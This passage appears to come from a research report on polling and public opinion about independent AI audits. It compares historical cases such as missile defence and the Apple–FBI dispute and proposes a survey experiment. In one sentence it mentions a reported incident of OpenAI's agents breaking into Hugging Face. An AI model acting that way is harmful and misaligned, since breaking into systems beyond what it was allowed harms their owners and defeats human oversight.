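| Knowledge Networks: Medicare will run out first | 35% → 58% | 35% → 38% | +9 |
| Knowledge Networks: no confidence in future benefits | 22% → 26% | 22% → 22% | −6 |

The news had no clear effect on the public as a whole. People likely to have seen it seem to have learned which fund would run out first, although the two results showing this are significant only by a lenient standard. Neither change in their beliefs about Medicare's condition was statistically significant. The second study in the article, on coverage of a new citizenship test, also found no discernible effect except among people who had seen the facts in the news.

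Inattention could explain much of this. In the Polimetrix sample, only 53 of 163 people, about a third, relied on a source that had reported the facts. If the news had affected them as much as the passage affected survey respondents, knowledge in the whole group would have risen by about five points and belief in a crisis by less than four. A sample of 163 could not reliably detect changes that small.

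Barabas and Jerit conclude that many people can recall facts from the news without changing their opinions. If so, publicising the results of AI tests may do little to win support for them. But the evidence is thin, because by their calculation the Polimetrix comparison had only a 54% chance of detecting an effect on beliefs as large as the one in the survey.

In a better-controlled comparison, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) randomly assigned registered voters in one city to a laboratory or a field experiment with newspaper material. Effects were again larger in the artificial setting, here the laboratory, especially on opinions closely tied to the content. The gap seemed to narrow when the delay between reading and answering was similar, so part of it may arise because laboratory subjects answer before they forget. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey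 experiment* notes that it had been unclear whether the effects of party cues outlast a typical survey.

A real campaign could also have larger effects than a survey, because people hear its messages for months. *Do voters follow?* found little sign of this for party cues in four rounds of interviews before, during and after the Norwegian government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. The cues had modest effects, and voters did not automatically change their position when their party did.

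### How the cases compare

The best guide among older policies depends on which feature of AI testing matters for the prediction. The table compares the four main American cases with AI testing.

| | Missile defence | Iran deal | NSA phone records | Apple and the FBI | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would people see a failure? | Only in an attack | Only if someone caught Iran cheating | They would see an attack, but not whether the records could have stopped it | Only if someone traced a break-in to the software | Only if an approved model did serious harm |
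| Is secrecy an obstacle? | Partly | Less for the terms than for any hidden sites | Yes | Little | Yes, for company data and any classified results |
| Do experts agree? | No | No | Few outsiders knew enough to say | Many security experts disagreed with officials | No |
| Do people with expertise stand to gain? | Contractors do | Little direct profit | The agency had a programme to defend | Apple had a product to protect | Developers and paid auditors do |
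| Are the parties divided? | Little on testing in 2000; Golden Dome is Trump's project | Strongly | Yes, and they changed sides | Somewhat | Somewhat on regulation, little on testing |
| Do people use the technology? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Many use AI, but not the tests |

AI testing resembles missile defence in that a year without an incident does not show that either one works. It can also be secret, as the phone records programme was, so two findings about surveillance may apply best where a government agency does the testing. Court approval reassured people, and supporters of the two parties switched positions on surveillance under a new president.

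The dispute between Apple and the FBI is the closest match to AI in that the company knows its product best and has an interest in what people believe about it. The dispute also suggests that personal experience with a product may have little effect on opinion, since iPhone owners were not clearly more likely than owners of other smartphones to side with Apple. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns whether it writes good emails, but this tells her very little about whether it could help make a weapon.

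An AI audit also differs from missile defence because it checks whether something else is safe, while missile defence is meant to provide the protection itself. The closest equivalent to an audit in the missile defence debate is the proposal that the Pentagon certify progress every year, which 59% of missile defence supporters favoured. No pollster asked what people would think of that rule if scientists called the certificates worthless.

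### From missile defence to AI audits

In May 2000, 57% of missile defence supporters withdrew their support when asked to suppose that many scientists thought it unlikely ever to work. An opponent of AI regulation might expect the same effect from telling people that many scientists say AI audits will not work.

Verasight found that 89% of people favoured independent review of powerful AI systems. If 57% of them changed their minds on hearing scientists' doubts, as supporters did in the 2000 poll, support would fall to 38%. But that poll had no comparison group, and 19% of supporters had also withdrawn their support on hearing how much the programme had already cost. If that many would have withdrawn whatever they heard, the scientists' doubts changed the minds of only 38% of supporters. An effect of that size would reduce support for independent review to about 55%, or to about 78% if only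 a third of the public heard the scientists, as with the Medicare news.

These figures are based on the assumption that people who support audits are as easy to discourage as people who supported missile defence. They could be easier to discourage, since a majority of 89% must include many people who have hardly thought about audits. Or they could resist the message, as people did on Syria. Their opinion of the scientists also matters, and Americans rate AI scientists somewhat worse than other scientists. Researchers could ask people how strongly they support audits and how much they trust scientists, then show the message to a random half of them and compare its effect on supporters with different levels of conviction and trust.

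The forecast also treats "missile defense will not work" and "AI audits will not work" as equivalent messages. The first means that interceptors would miss the missile, while the second could mean that auditors would overlook dangers, that companies would deceive them, or that good tests do not exist yet. People who hear that companies would cheat may well ask for tougher auditors. The 2000 poll also did not include scientists who disagreed, and a debate about AI would. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, a scientist and a journalist were about equally persuasive, but neither had an obvious stake, as a critic of audits who works for an AI company would. An experiment could randomly vary the reason critics give, their employer, and whether other scientists reply.

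Even if the message lowered confidence in audits as much as in missile defence, support for audits might fall less. A voter can reasonably support a measure when its benefit, multiplied by the chance that it works, exceeds its cost. Suppose she values either protection at 100, puts the cost of missile defence at 40, and puts the cost of audits at 5 because companies would pay for them. Scientists then lower her estimate that each will work from 60% to 20%. The expected benefit of each falls from 60 to 20, so she should stop supporting missile defence but continue to support audits.

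This argument weakens if a useless audit does harm, for example by giving people what Newsom called a false sense of security. Someone who believes it does might stop supporting audits because she wants something stricter, such as a halt to AI development. A pollster who offered only "support" or "oppose" would count her with people who want no rules. Pollsters should therefore ask whether audits would work, whether the law should require them, and what people would prefer instead.

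Circumstances have also changed. People who have heard that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face may want audits more, or may doubt that anyone can test such systems safely. A presidential veto of an audit law could also make audits as partisan as cap and trade, and the views of experts in general might then stop mattering. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger 2019) argues that findings about society can become outdated, and that this is a potentially large source of error when society changes rapidly. By this argument, a finding about missile defence from 2000 may be outdated by now, and one about AI audits from 2026 could become outdated much faster.

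A single survey could test much of the forecast. Researchers would ask half the sample about Golden Dome and the other half about compulsory AI audits. Within each half, one random group would answer the same question twice, to show how many people change their answers without new information. Before answering again, a second group would read that many scientists say the measure will not work. A third would read the same statement with a reply from other scientists.

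Repeating the missile defence question is worth the expense, because the 2000 result may no longer hold. If scientific doubt reduced support for Golden Dome far more than it reduced support for audits in the same month, the likely reason would be the difference between the policies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two drops in support, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each of the six groups, or about 4,700 in all. They could interview everyone again a month later to see how much of the change lasted.

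Every respondent would still see the message in the survey. To find out what happens when most people are not paying attention, researchers would have to interview people before and after the publication of a real report criticising AI audits, and ask where they get their news.
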